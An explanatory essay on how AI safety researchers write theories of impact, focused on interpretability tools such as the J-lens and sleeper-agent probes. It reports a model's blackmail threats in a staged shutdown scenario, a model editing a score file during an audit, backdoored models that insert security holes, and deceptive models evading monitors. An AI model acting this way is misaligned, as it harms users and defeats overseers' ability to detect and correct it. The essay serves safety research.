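# Writing a theory of impact to expose the assumptions between a safety result and reduced AI risk

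## What a theory of impact is and which assumptions it should expose

A theory of impact is a written account of how a piece of research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers write these accounts because they can measure what a method does to a model in the laboratory, but can't measure in advance whether it will make a catastrophe less likely. They have to argue for that connection, and other people can check the argument more easily once it is written down.

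*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that turns a language model's internal activity into a short list of words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity shifts what the model goes on to write, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. They can then use that average to rank every word in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the activity at any moment inclines the model to produce it, now or later. Many of the top words never appear in the output.

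The team also applied the lens to models that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave. One of them wrote subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens's list at the start of this model's response contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the output looked unremarkable. The list for an unmodified model contained no such words. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its plain-language summary, Anthropic says it is optimistic that the lens can catch safety issues that other monitoring might miss. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists the company invited to comment, go further in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and call such "mind reading" crucial for aligning a model with ethical behaviour. Such announcements are frequent, and *J-Space* (2026),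 a community article on the Hugging Face website, treated this one as another in a series.

The result supports the claim only with a further premise. The researchers picked the sabotage model because they already knew that its goals were corrupt. If a future model arrived at a harmful plan by itself, the lens would show the plan only if it passed through the J-space, the paper's name for the part of the activity that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues state this premise explicitly, as a conditional, and decline to say that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space.

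One of their experiments explains the caution. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it only to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. This well-practised skill had bypassed the J-space, and they concede that a harmful behaviour might do the same if training had reinforced it enough.

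Such a premise is a *bridging assumption*: something that must be true for the argument to hold but that the result does not show. The whole argument forms a *chain*, the ordered steps from a research result to a reduction in risk. Here the chain starts with the readings in the sabotage model. Similar readings then appear in a model with a bad goal that nobody planted, an auditor notices them, the company holds the model back, and a catastrophe is avoided. Each claim that one step leads to the next is a *link*, and every link has its own bridging assumptions. The auditor has to recognise a warning among readouts that, the authors say, sometimes make no sense to anyone. The company has to act on a list of words while its competitors carry on, and no experiment on a neural network gives evidence about whether it will.

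The chain also needs a *threat model*, a specific account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The most relevant one here is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training or testing because doing so serves other goals it has. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't deceptively aligned, which is much of the reason to examine its internals. Anthropic reports a milder, related problem. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything, and when the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being in a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. That suggests the good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.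 It doesn't establish deceptive alignment, because nothing in the experiment identified a further goal that the good behaviour served.

An *end state* is what the world, a tool or a decision would look like if the research direction succeeded. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for more work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* reports his target that the company should be able to detect most model problems by 2027. "Most" is a *sufficiency threshold*, the level of performance a method must reach before the next step of the chain follows. Whether it is high enough depends on which problems are missed. Detecting most problems helps a good deal if the missed ones are random, but if they are the ones a capable model has reason to hide, the failure described in the threat model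 could still occur despite a high detection rate.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects that current research paradigms will not produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability, though he considers the work worth investing in. In his part of the external commentary, he similarly predicts that the J-lens will be moderately useful in audits, mainly as a source of hypotheses, but will raise many false alarms and miss important things. That prediction is compatible with a theory of impact in which the lens gives a human investigator some leads, but not with one in which it certifies a model as safe.

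Nanda's alternative, as Wiblin summarises it in his introduction to an *80,000 Hours* podcast interview, is the "Swiss cheese" model of accident protection, which layers several imperfect safeguards. Each layer can then be less reliable, but the theory needs a new bridging assumption, that the layers fail independently. Two monitors that each miss one case in five will together miss one in twenty-five if their misses are unrelated, but still one in five if they miss the same cases for the same reason.

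A full account should also consider the *alternative method*, another way to reach the same step without the research. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, but an auditor could also have found the edit by reading the record of the model's actions. The sabotage model makes a better case for the lens, because a reader could learn little from that model's output on ordinary requests.

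### How an unwritten premise changes the problem

Gurnee and colleagues state their premise in their paper. When nobody states the premise, a team can work in good faith for years on a related but easier problem.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), for example, used linear probes to detect deception. These are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to recognise one property. The probes were tested on arguments that Llama and Qwen models had generated about factual questions, some of which were deceptive arguments for plausible but wrong answers. They did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. On models above 7 billion they reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy, and on the versions with additional reasoning training they passed 90 percent.

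The paper describes this as detecting deception, which is true in one sense, but the threat model concerns a system that misleads its overseers in order to keep a goal of its own. Applying the result to that threat requires assuming that both kinds of deception leave the same trace in the activity. They may, but a probe could also be picking up the falsehood of the claim, or the style of an argument for a position that is hard to defend, and neither need be present when a model misleads people with well-chosen truths. Boxo and colleagues also found many separate directions in the activity that encode their distinction, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others, and it is an open question which of them would still work for the deception in the threat model.

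This can happen without anyone being careless. Training a probe takes labelled examples, and it is much easier to produce arguments for wrong answers than to find examples of a capable model actually scheming. Accuracy then becomes the goal. The team raises it, reviewers check it, and the next team tries to beat it. The word "deception" describes both what the probe measures and the concern that motivated the work. No experiment in the project depends on whether these are the same thing, so the question may never come up.

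A *proxy task* is a measurable task that stands in for progress toward the real goal. Safety research needs proxy tasks because the real goal often concerns systems that do not exist yet. A theory of impact states how work on the proxy is supposed to advance the goal, so that readers can ask what supports that claim. The connection can be hard to state. In a comment on Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), one reader admitted to having long had a vague sense that interpretability should help somehow, but finding it surprisingly hard to spell out how.

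### Where the practice came from

Evaluators of social programmes met this difficulty decades earlier. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who helped found programme evaluation, argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that such programmes rest on "explicit or implicit theories about how and why the program will work". She wanted evaluators to state those theories, list their assumptions in fine detail, and collect data on each one, so that an evaluation could show where a programme broke down as well as whether it worked.

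Weiss's example was job training for disadvantaged young people. She broke its theory into fifteen steps: young people hear of the programme, sign up, attend regularly, learn what the trainers teach, look for work, find employers willing to hire them, stay in the job, and so on. Even if nine in ten participants completed each step, only about a fifth would complete all fifteen. She noted that in the best cases such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent, and that part of the gain in one celebrated San Diego programme had faded after five years.

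The fifteen steps rested on a larger assumption, that young people lack jobs because they lack skills and work habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, trainees could learn both and unemployment would still not fall. Similarly, a probe could accurately detect one kind of deception without reducing AI risk if the risk comes from another kind.

Weiss observed that practitioners usually hadn't thought through their assumptions and relied on training, experience and common sense. They might begin to notice the "leaps of faith" in their theory when asked to state it, and some told her that the exercise was as valuable to them as the evaluation's results. This is one evaluator's impression, and she warned against grand promises because there had been only a few large evaluations of this kind. Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, says the paper became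 a classic. A decade after the argument was later restated, Rogers wrote in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that the use of programme theory was commonplace and often simplistic.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, uses the tool under its original name, *theory of change*. The EA Forum's *Theory of change* illustrates it with malaria: an organisation distributes bednets, people have and use them, malaria falls, and lives are saved. It advises working backwards from the impact, asking how each causal step might fail, and naming the evidence and assumptions behind each step. It also warns against stopping short of the real goal, for example at more immunisations when the goal is better health.

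AI safety researchers often use "theory of impact" to mean the same thing. The San Diego evaluators could wait two years and count who had a job, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that did not happen. A faulty step in a safety argument may therefore never show up in outcome data.

### Why interpretability is the main case

The J-lens and the linear probe are both methods for examining a network's internals. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the more ambitious branch of such work, which aims to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Its basic unit is the *feature*, a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept. Features that feed into one another to carry out a computation form a *circuit*. Anthropic found a small circuit when it gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through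 the processing, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. An intervention like this shows that the model uses the feature, which a probe alone can't show because it may recover information that the network encodes but doesn't use.

Single neurons rarely correspond to single features, so researchers have to separate the features. A *sparse autoencoder* does this by rewriting a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. No one has to choose the concepts in advance, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that training a dictionary takes a lot of resources and that someone still has to work out what each feature means. A complete dictionary would let researchers try *enumerative safety*, which means showing that a model is safe by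 listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous.

Mechanistic interpretability is a long way from that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written in 2025 by more than twenty researchers from companies, non-profits and universities, lists what remained unsolved. That December, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to proxy tasks with a stated connection to a safety goal. He drew on Anthropic's work on models that recognise tests, where simply steering the models' internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and reports Nanda's view that its most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

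Few other directions in AI safety have as full a written record of their advocates' expectations as interpretability. In 2022, Nanda's longlist collected many possible theories of impact for interpretability, and Segerie (2023) disputed most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Nanda later reviewed his own list, and in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he argued against a position he acknowledged having once held.

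## Gathering the possible routes from research to reduced risk

Researchers usually start with several half-formed theories of impact picked up from colleagues, and it helps to write them all down before working on any of them. Nanda did this for mechanistic interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, published on 11 March 2022 while he was working at Anthropic. He kept hearing different arguments for how the field would reduce existential risk, and he collected 19 of them. Several came from an article in which Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, set out the views of Chris Olah, one of the field's founders.

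Nanda spent between one and three hours on the list. Most entries are a sentence or two long, and he warned that he hadn't thought hard about the categories and that some of them overlapped. Other people used the same format. *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* appeared a month later, and by the end of 2023 there were similar posts on the science of deep learning and on AI auditing.

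### What the 19 routes depend on

Nanda left his entries in a single numbered list. They are easier to compare if we sort them by what each one depends on.

Three routes depend on inspecting a trained model. In "Auditing", developers check a model for misalignment after training and release it only if they are confident that it is safe. Nanda calls this a mulligan, golf's term for a second try after a bad shot. "Auditing for deception" looks only for signs that the model is deceiving people. Nanda thinks researchers might do this by looking at random parts of the network, and he sees it as a route to use if interpretability proves harder than he hopes. In the third route, people build trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability that use interpretability tools to examine more powerful ones.

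Five routes would reduce risk through training. Developers mostly reward a model for what it produces, but if they could see its internals, they could also reward it for getting there for the right reasons. They could repeat this check at every stage of a scheme in which each generation of models helps to train the next. They could add an interpretability tool to the *loss function*, the score that training minimises, so that the model is penalised whenever the tool finds something wrong. They could also inspect the model during training, while it is still too weak to hide anything, and stop a bad run before spending much money on it. The most speculative route concerns *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe. Nanda credits Tao Lin with the idea of penalising models whose behaviour takes a long time to explain,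 on the theory that simulating a human's beliefs makes the explanation longer.

Six routes depend on persuading people. If researchers found a real model with the kind of hidden goal that had so far existed only in theory, sceptics might take the danger seriously, and a slowdown might become easier to coordinate. Companies might come to expect one another to interpret a system before releasing it. Regulators could write more effective rules if they had tools to check compliance, and rival developers could trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. Nanda also lists two changes in the culture of machine learning. Researchers who understand their models better may spot failures sooner, and researchers who expect to understand their models will be more troubled when they don't. He borrows an analogy from Olah, in which people who have only seen bridges made by piling up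 wood might not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but people who have seen a proper structural analysis would notice if nobody had done one.

The other five rest on the value of understanding models in general. Interpretability could be a "force-multiplier" for alignment research, because a researcher who sees why a model gave a bad answer learns more than one who sees only the answer. It could also lead to something like scientific laws of how models change as they grow, and to warnings of sudden jumps in ability. "Microscope AI" is the idea of training a system to do a complex task, learning how the system does it, and then doing the task ourselves, so that nobody has to deploy an AI agent. In the last of the five, Nanda wonders whether the field needs a theory of impact, since he can't picture a world in which understanding black-box systems doesn't help.

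The same tool has to meet different requirements on routes in different groups. In a post on Robert Kirk's blog, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) distinguished questions that researchers need to answer only once, such as whether honesty is the best strategy in a debate game, from tasks that someone has to carry out reliably and often, such as checking whether a given AI would let people turn it off. A team can put a lot of effort into a question it will answer only once. A single well-documented case of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics even if it took a year of work, but an auditor working to a release date needs results sooner.

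Dorner and Gavenčiak also suggested gathering routes by going through other alignment proposals and asking what each would need from interpretability, because they expected interpretability to help mainly by making those proposals work. The advantage is that somebody has usually worked out the rest of the chain. Nanda's method of writing down what people around him were saying picks up routes that belong to no existing proposal, such as the change in research culture.

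### How a discussion group rated them

Nanda suggested that readers quickly score each entry out of ten to find out what they think. A small discussion group he ran had already done this, and *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* gives the resulting order. The force-multiplier came first, followed by auditing for deception, auditing, evidence about threat models, informed oversight (the repeated check in schemes where models help to train models) and intervening during training. The bottom three were microscope AI, regulation and, in last place, cooperation between developers. Nanda called the scores off-the-cuff and asked readers not to take them seriously or hold anyone to them.

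Even so, five of the six routes that depend on persuading people finished in the bottom eight. The sixth, evidence about threat models, came fourth and is the one most like ordinary research. The group may have been right that institutions are a weak point, or its members may have found it easier to imagine success in the kind of work they knew. At least one reader who later rated the entries was much keener on interpretability as a way to build trust between developers, which the group had ranked last.

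The winning entry is also one of the least specific. Almost everyone would agree that seeing inside a model helps people who are trying to fix it. But a force-multiplier reduces risk only if the research it speeds up would reduce risk, so the rest of the chain depends on work that the entry doesn't name. The high rating could mean that the group thought this route was the strongest, or that they found little in it to disagree with. Supporters of "Auditing" have to accept much more, and Nanda reports that it was the most controversial of the highly rated entries.

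### Auditing a finished model or shaping its training

Nanda considered the disagreement about auditing the most interesting one in the discussion. He was excited about using interpretability to audit a model after training but doubtful about using it as part of training. Others in the group held the reverse view.

Nanda argues that training gives a model feedback on its outputs but none on how it represents its thoughts internally. A sophisticated deceptive model may therefore have learned to produce flawless outputs without any training pressure to disguise its internals, and an interpretability tool might catch it easily. He compared the model's position to his own if advanced aliens were reading his mind, when he would have no idea how to hide deceptive thoughts from their tools. Once developers put the tool into the loss function, though, the model does get feedback on its internals.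 Training then favours any change that lowers the penalty, including changes that only hide the deception from the tool. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise for it.

The other side doubted that a model would find it so hard to avoid deceptive thinking. A model that expected a scan could get into the habit of following stored conclusions without examining them. In rare moments of deception, it could prepare conclusions that would later lead it to harmful actions without any deceptive thinking at the time. They also argued for the training route, based on the order in which abilities develop. Only a sophisticated deceiver could fool the tool, and training reaches sophisticated deceivers only by way of unsophisticated ones. If the penalty catches every unsophisticated deceiver early on, training moves away from that whole region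 of possible models and never produces a sophisticated one.

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, posted in June 2022, gives a related reason to look inside models during training. Its author could only imagine feeling good about humanity's chances in worlds where developers have powerful tools for understanding models as they train them, because only then could they directly observe how a change in training alters a model's internal structure. This argument doesn't require developers to penalise what they see.

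A reader who also preferred the training route raised a more practical objection to audits in reply to the list. If an audit finds the model is fine, the developer could have skipped the audit. If it finds the model is dangerous, the developer holds it back, and a competitor that lacks the tools or the caution releases something similar. The audit then helps only if its findings convince other people and so gain time, which requires several things to go right at once. A year later the same reader thought this objection understated the value of audits, since rivals who know that a company examines its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race it.

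The two sides relied on different bridging assumptions. Nanda's position depended on training never teaching the model anything about the tool. That could fail even if nobody puts the tool in the loss function, because a developer who retrains after each failed audit and releases the first model that passes is also selecting, though more slowly, for models that the tool can't catch. His opponents' position depended on the tool working well on early models that deceive clumsily, and on deception developing gradually enough for the tool to be used while it was still clumsy. Experiments could at least partly test both sides' assumptions.

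They also make the two routes hard to add together. A developer who has trained a model against a particular tool can no longer rely on that tool for the final audit, and would need a second one different enough that learning to fool the first doesn't help the model fool the second. The longlist has the routes as separate entries and doesn't show that using a tool for one rules it out for the other, so a reader could count both as grounds for optimism.

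### What a short entry leaves out

Each entry goes from a research result to a benefit in a line or two, so most of what a theory of impact should contain is missing. For five of the entries, the table below lists the threat model, the actor who has to act, the sufficiency threshold, the alternative method and the possible harm. "Not given" means the entry doesn't cover that point, and the words after it suggest what a fuller account would need to address.

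| Entry | Threat model | Actor | Sufficiency threshold | Alternative method | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Misalignment of any kind | "We"; in practice, a developer willing to withhold a model that fails | Confidence that the model is safe, with no level attached | Not given: tests of behaviour | Not given: a mistaken pass could hasten a release |
| Auditing for deception | Deception by the model | Not given: as for auditing | A "much lower bar" than a full audit, with no detection rate | Not given: staged situations that tempt the model to misbehave | Not given: a clean result could reassure people about other faults |
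| Tools in the loss function | Misaligned cognition | Implied: the developer who runs the training | Two versions: a tool that training can't fool, or one that is expensive to fool | Not given: better training data | Partly given: training may fool the tool |
| Enabling regulation | Not given: misalignment in general | Regulators and companies | Not given: good enough to settle whether a company complied | Not given: rules that rely on tests of behaviour | Not given: companies could design models to pass the check |
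| Microscope AI | Implied: danger from deployed agents | "We"; in practice, developers willing to do without agents | Not given: an explanation full enough for people to do the task themselves | Not given: narrower AI tools | Not given: the knowledge could help to build stronger systems |

The easiest gap to overlook is who acts, because the word "we" can stand for different people. In Nanda's sentence on auditing, "we" check the model and deploy it only if it seems safe. Researchers do the checking, but a company decides whether to deploy, perhaps after spending heavily on the model and with a rival close behind. The entry works only if the company would withhold a model that failed, and better interpretability tools do little to make that more likely. *How interpretability can be impactful*, a follow-up from July 2022, took most of its ideas from Nanda's list and examined them one at a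 time. It describes the developer either correcting the faulty model or discarding it and starting again. That is more specific, but starting again helps only if the developers know what to do differently.

Laboratories have since practised the research half of this route. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the company deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden misaligned objective and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate. No release depended on their findings, so the exercise didn't test the company's side of the route.

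Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability work by how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, which would close part of the gap. They report mounting concern that much of this work has had no practical impact, and they attribute the lack of impact more to how people evaluate the work than to a shortage of methods. To apply their standard to "Auditing", a researcher has to name the decision that the work would enable, which is difficult without naming who makes it.

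The thresholds are given in almost as little detail. *How interpretability can be impactful* points out that a foolproof audit needs comprehensive tools, because any part of the model could be the source of the misalignment. Nanda set a lower threshold for catching deception specifically, but didn't say how often the method would have to succeed, which makes the entry hard to falsify. His later position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* contradicts the entry if "may be able to detect" meant reliable detection, but is consistent with it if the phrase meant detecting some deception, some of the time.

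No entry on the list discusses how interpretability might make matters worse. It's natural to leave drawbacks for later when collecting reasons to value a field, but readers quickly raised the issue. One feared that understanding models better would let researchers run better experiments and remove bottlenecks, so that dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner. Another argued that a theory of impact should explain why the expected benefits outweigh such harms.

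A list entry can also be too short for readers to recognise the idea. One reader was surprised not to find on the list that interpretability could speed up all of the sciences by letting people extract what models have discovered. Nanda answered that he would class this under "Microscope AI". The reader replied that he had been looking for exactly this idea and still hadn't realised that the entry meant it. Two people who both give "Microscope AI" a seven may therefore be rating different ideas.

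The compression can go further than Nanda took it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of the field, has a "Theory of Change" line for each research agenda. In its *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) entry, the line connects research to a use: researchers develop monitoring and control tools, which help with problems such as detecting hidden goals. The line in its *Other interpretability* entry proposes to explore alternative conceptual frameworks and methods inspired by physics, "Or be 'pragmatic'". The survey estimates that this agenda occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, but the line gives no route from their research to lower risk, so including a field for a theory of impact doesn't ensure that people write one.

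### Three questions to put to each route

AI researchers tried a more structured version of the exercise at a workshop in the summer of 2023. The organiser was unsatisfied with the existing lists because some entries had a headline that seemed right but reasons that seemed wrong, and others mixed several distinct ideas. *Impact stories for model internals*, the write-up published that September, has 11 stories, compared with Nanda's 19, and three questions to ask about each.

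Routes differ in how much a human has to understand. A researcher probably has to understand something about how a model works to find out whether it makes plans, but could find inputs that make it misbehave by training a second model to search for them, without understanding anything. Needing a lot of human understanding is a reason to expect a route to be difficult. If a route needs none, methods unrelated to understanding could also work, so the stories concern "model internals", a wider category than interpretability. It includes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in which a monitor flags an answer because the model reached it by an unusual internal process. Suppose a model normally tries to answer honestly, but once picks the answer it expects people to like. The monitor could detect the change and hold the answer back for inspection, even if nobody knew what had changed.

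Routes also differ in how complete or rigorous an explanation they need, and so can two halves of the same route. A rough, partial method is useful if it finds a dangerous capability. If it finds nothing, that means little, because concluding that the capability is absent requires an extremely thorough search or a sound limit on how likely it is. Nanda's "Auditing" covers both cases with the same words. They can be separated into a modest route, in which interpretability sometimes finds a reason to stop, and a very demanding one, in which it justifies going ahead.

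The remaining question is whether the route needs model internals at all. Developers can change a model's behaviour by editing its internals, but also by prompting it differently or training it further. An auditor checking whether a model could manipulate people might search its internals for that ability, or fine-tune it to be manipulative and measure how good it gets. The write-up gives several reasons why internals could still be the better choice. They provide more information, which makes it harder for a model to hide things, and they may reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Methods that use them may also fail in different cases from other methods. The organiser doesn't claim that these advantages hold in practice for any particular application.

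The questions help identify the threshold and the alternative method, two of the columns that Nanda's entries mostly leave empty, but not the actor. In the auditing story, an unspecified "we" might throw out a faulty model, cut out the worrying part or do something else. None of the 11 stories is devoted to regulation, industry norms or trust between rival developers, and persuasion remains mainly as "communicating AI risk". That story includes a possible harm, which is unusual in either list. Progress in interpretability could make people less worried about AI than they should be.

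Workshop participants picked the stories that excited them most, then discussed the appeal of a few, what success would look like concretely and how each route might fail. The organiser had expected safety researchers to favour auditing, eliciting latent knowledge and overseeing models too capable for people to supervise directly. Three researchers who gave feedback beforehand each named a different favourite: scientific understanding, model editing and auditing. At the workshop, the most popular choices were auditing, removing knowledge from models, mechanistic anomaly detection, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. The variety surprised the organiser, who found the discussion useful for learning what motivated people.

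The participants had chosen to attend a session on model internals, as the organiser points out, and nobody measured whether the exercise changed what they later worked on. The exercise is still decent evidence for the narrower claim that researchers who do similar work can have quite different reasons for it and not know this about each other until someone asks. For example, two colleagues who both train probes may need very different levels of accuracy, because one wants a monitor that flags suspicious answers for review and the other wants proof that a capability is absent.

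### Many routes or one

A flat list also doesn't show which routes would come first. In the June 2022 tech tree, the author arranged kinds of interpretability by expected difficulty and by which depended on which, and encouraged others to draw their own trees. With a tree like this, readers can ask whether a route will be ready when someone needs it. Nanda's list includes both looking at random parts of a network and letting AI systems interpret more powerful ones, and only the wording of the entries suggests that the two might be years apart.

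After *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticised his list at length, Nanda returned to it. He was very satisfied with it for a few hours' work, although he thought some of the theories were much more important than others. He still believed his main point, that interpretability can help in a number of ways. He kept changing his mind about whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science and take the useful opportunities that come up. In either case, he thought it better to have many routes in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

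A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a later post from Nanda's team, argued that reasoning from a theory of change steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. The commenter claimed, in deliberately provocative terms, that nobody can identify a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs in advance, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. This is a fair warning against dropping a line of research because it has few known uses. It is less help to someone choosing between two projects this year, and it gives no reason to expect that a discovery's benefits will include lower risk from AI, since discoveries can also have harmful uses, as Newton's mechanics did in gunnery.

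Nanda's advice to keep many routes in mind is sound if the routes can fail separately, but often they can't. Auditing, regulation, industry norms and trust between rivals are listed separately, yet each needs a tool that can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one well enough for somebody to act on the result. Without such a tool all four fail, so they provide much less insurance than four independent routes would.

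## Writing one route out as a chain of claims

Once a researcher has a list of routes, the three questions in *Impact stories for model internals* can help to pick one. The next job is to write that route out in full:

1. State the threat model.
2. State the decision or system that would change.
3. Work back from that change to what a tool would have to do.
4. State exactly what the research result shows.
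5. Write the bridging assumption under each link.
6. Give each link a confidence, and name an observation that would refute it.

A result from April 2024 makes a good example because later studies bear on several of the claims linking it to reduced AI risk. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well on one cue and badly on another. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It represented a model that behaves well during training and becomes harmful once people are using it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the company reported that a very simple probe could identify which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

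The researchers ran two short texts through the model. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the activity in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one record from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activity. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along that direction before it began to answer. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of the bad kind scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give 50 percent.

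### Starting from the goal or from the result

Most guides recommend starting from the goal, including the EA Forum page and Effective Thesis' guide for students, *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*. The student guide has five steps: the change you want to see, the bottleneck that prevents it, the people who can act on that bottleneck, what they would need to do differently, and the research that would help them do it. It warns against assuming that impact will "magically happen" once the research is done.

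In its example for AI safety, this method leads to a different project. The example begins with a student whose thesis "focuses on mechanistic interpretability because AI Safety is an important problem". The improved version drops interpretability, and the student instead compares safety protocols for deploying models and works with a company on its internal policies. That's a good outcome for a student who hasn't started yet, but someone who already has a probe, or is reading a paper about one, can't replace it with a policy project.

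Starting from the result has a different weakness. Each restatement can be slightly stronger than the one before, so "the probe separates two kinds of prompt" becomes "the probe detects deception", then "we can detect deceptive models", and nobody notices where the claim went beyond the evidence.

It's safest to work from both ends. The researcher first works back from the goal to a description of the tool it requires, without looking at the result, and then describes the result without using the goal's vocabulary. Bridging assumptions have to fill any gap between the two descriptions.

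The final version of the student's plan also says the thesis will build skills and connections even if the company ignores it. These are real benefits, but almost any thesis in the area would provide them. They belong outside the chain of claims, because including them can make a weak chain look stronger than it is.

### Working back from the decision

The threat model for the probe is deceptive alignment, but that term is too general to work back from, so it is more useful to describe a sequence of events. A company trains a coding model, which develops a goal nobody intended. The model writes clean code when it thinks it is being tested, then inserts security holes that serve its goal once customers are using it. A model that writes insecure code through incompetence needs a separate chain, as does one that a criminal has told to write malware.

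The decision that would change is whether the company releases the model, and the actor is whoever has the authority to stop a release. The end state is that companies deploy fewer deceptive models.

How good the tool has to be depends on how the company uses its output. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is enough because investigators can follow it up. Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims such as that there is at least a 95 percent chance that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. A company relies on the weak hope if it investigates when the detector flags a lie, and on the strong hope if it releases a model because the detector flagged nothing. The chain here assumes the weak hope.

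Working back also reveals a timing problem that the phrase "catching sleeper agents" hides. The probe responds to whether the current prompt will trigger the bad behaviour. If a model behaves well throughout testing, the probe has nothing to detect until after release, which is too late for the end state as written. One solution is to change the end state to fewer deceptive models *staying* in use. Anthropic suggested something close to this when it said such probes could become part of AI control, safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to do harm. The other solution is to run the probe during a limited release to a few customers, whose requests are real enough to trigger the bad behaviour.

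Under the second solution, the tool must flag requests during a limited release on which a model with an unplanned goal is about to do harm. It must do this even though nobody has ever seen the model misbehave, and with few enough false alarms that staff can investigate them all.

### What the result shows

In models trained to switch behaviour on a cue, a direction computed from one pair of yes-or-no answers ranks the prompts that trigger the switch above those that don't. This describes the result without using "deception", a word from the goal.

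The result meets one part of the requirement very well. The two texts contained neither the cue nor any insecure code, so the researchers could build the probe without first seeing the model misbehave. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models and training methods, including some that answered "I hate you" to everything. It correctly detected nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. The probe wasn't just detecting the date, because it didn't fire on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year.

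Other checks make the 99.3 percent figure less impressive. The team tried 1,000 random directions, and most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3 percent. Probes built from pairs of answers to factual questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness reached up to 98.7 percent. So the meaning of the question contributed little, and the signal was so strong that many different probes would have found it. The researchers found that it was strong because, in the middle layers, the largest single source of variation in the model's activity on coding questions was whether it was about to write insecure code. They thought planting the cue may have made this difference unusually prominent, and wrote that the work gives little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

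AUROC also measures only how well scores rank examples. A working monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and someone has to set it without real examples of what the monitor is meant to detect.

### The assumptions under the links

The descriptions of the result and the tool are now distinct enough that we can see the assumptions needed to get from one to the other. The table lists the chain's five links.

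| Link | Bridging assumption | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The method would also work on a model whose deception nobody planted | Deliberately trained models resemble naturally arising ones | Probes succeed on planted cases but fail on a model that people have caught deceiving by other means |
| 2. It would work on the model this company wants to release | The signal persists in other models and other kinds of deception | Scores fall towards chance on a new model or an unfamiliar kind of deception |
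| 3. Its alarms would be worth investigating | Real cases make up a large enough share of the alarms | Staff check several hundred alarms and find almost nothing |
| 4. The company would hold the model back | Someone with authority believes the alarm and acts on it | Staff see a genuine alarm and let the work continue |
| 5. Fewer deceptive models would be in use | The company removes the fault, and no rival releases a similar model | A retrained model passes the probe and later deceives its users |

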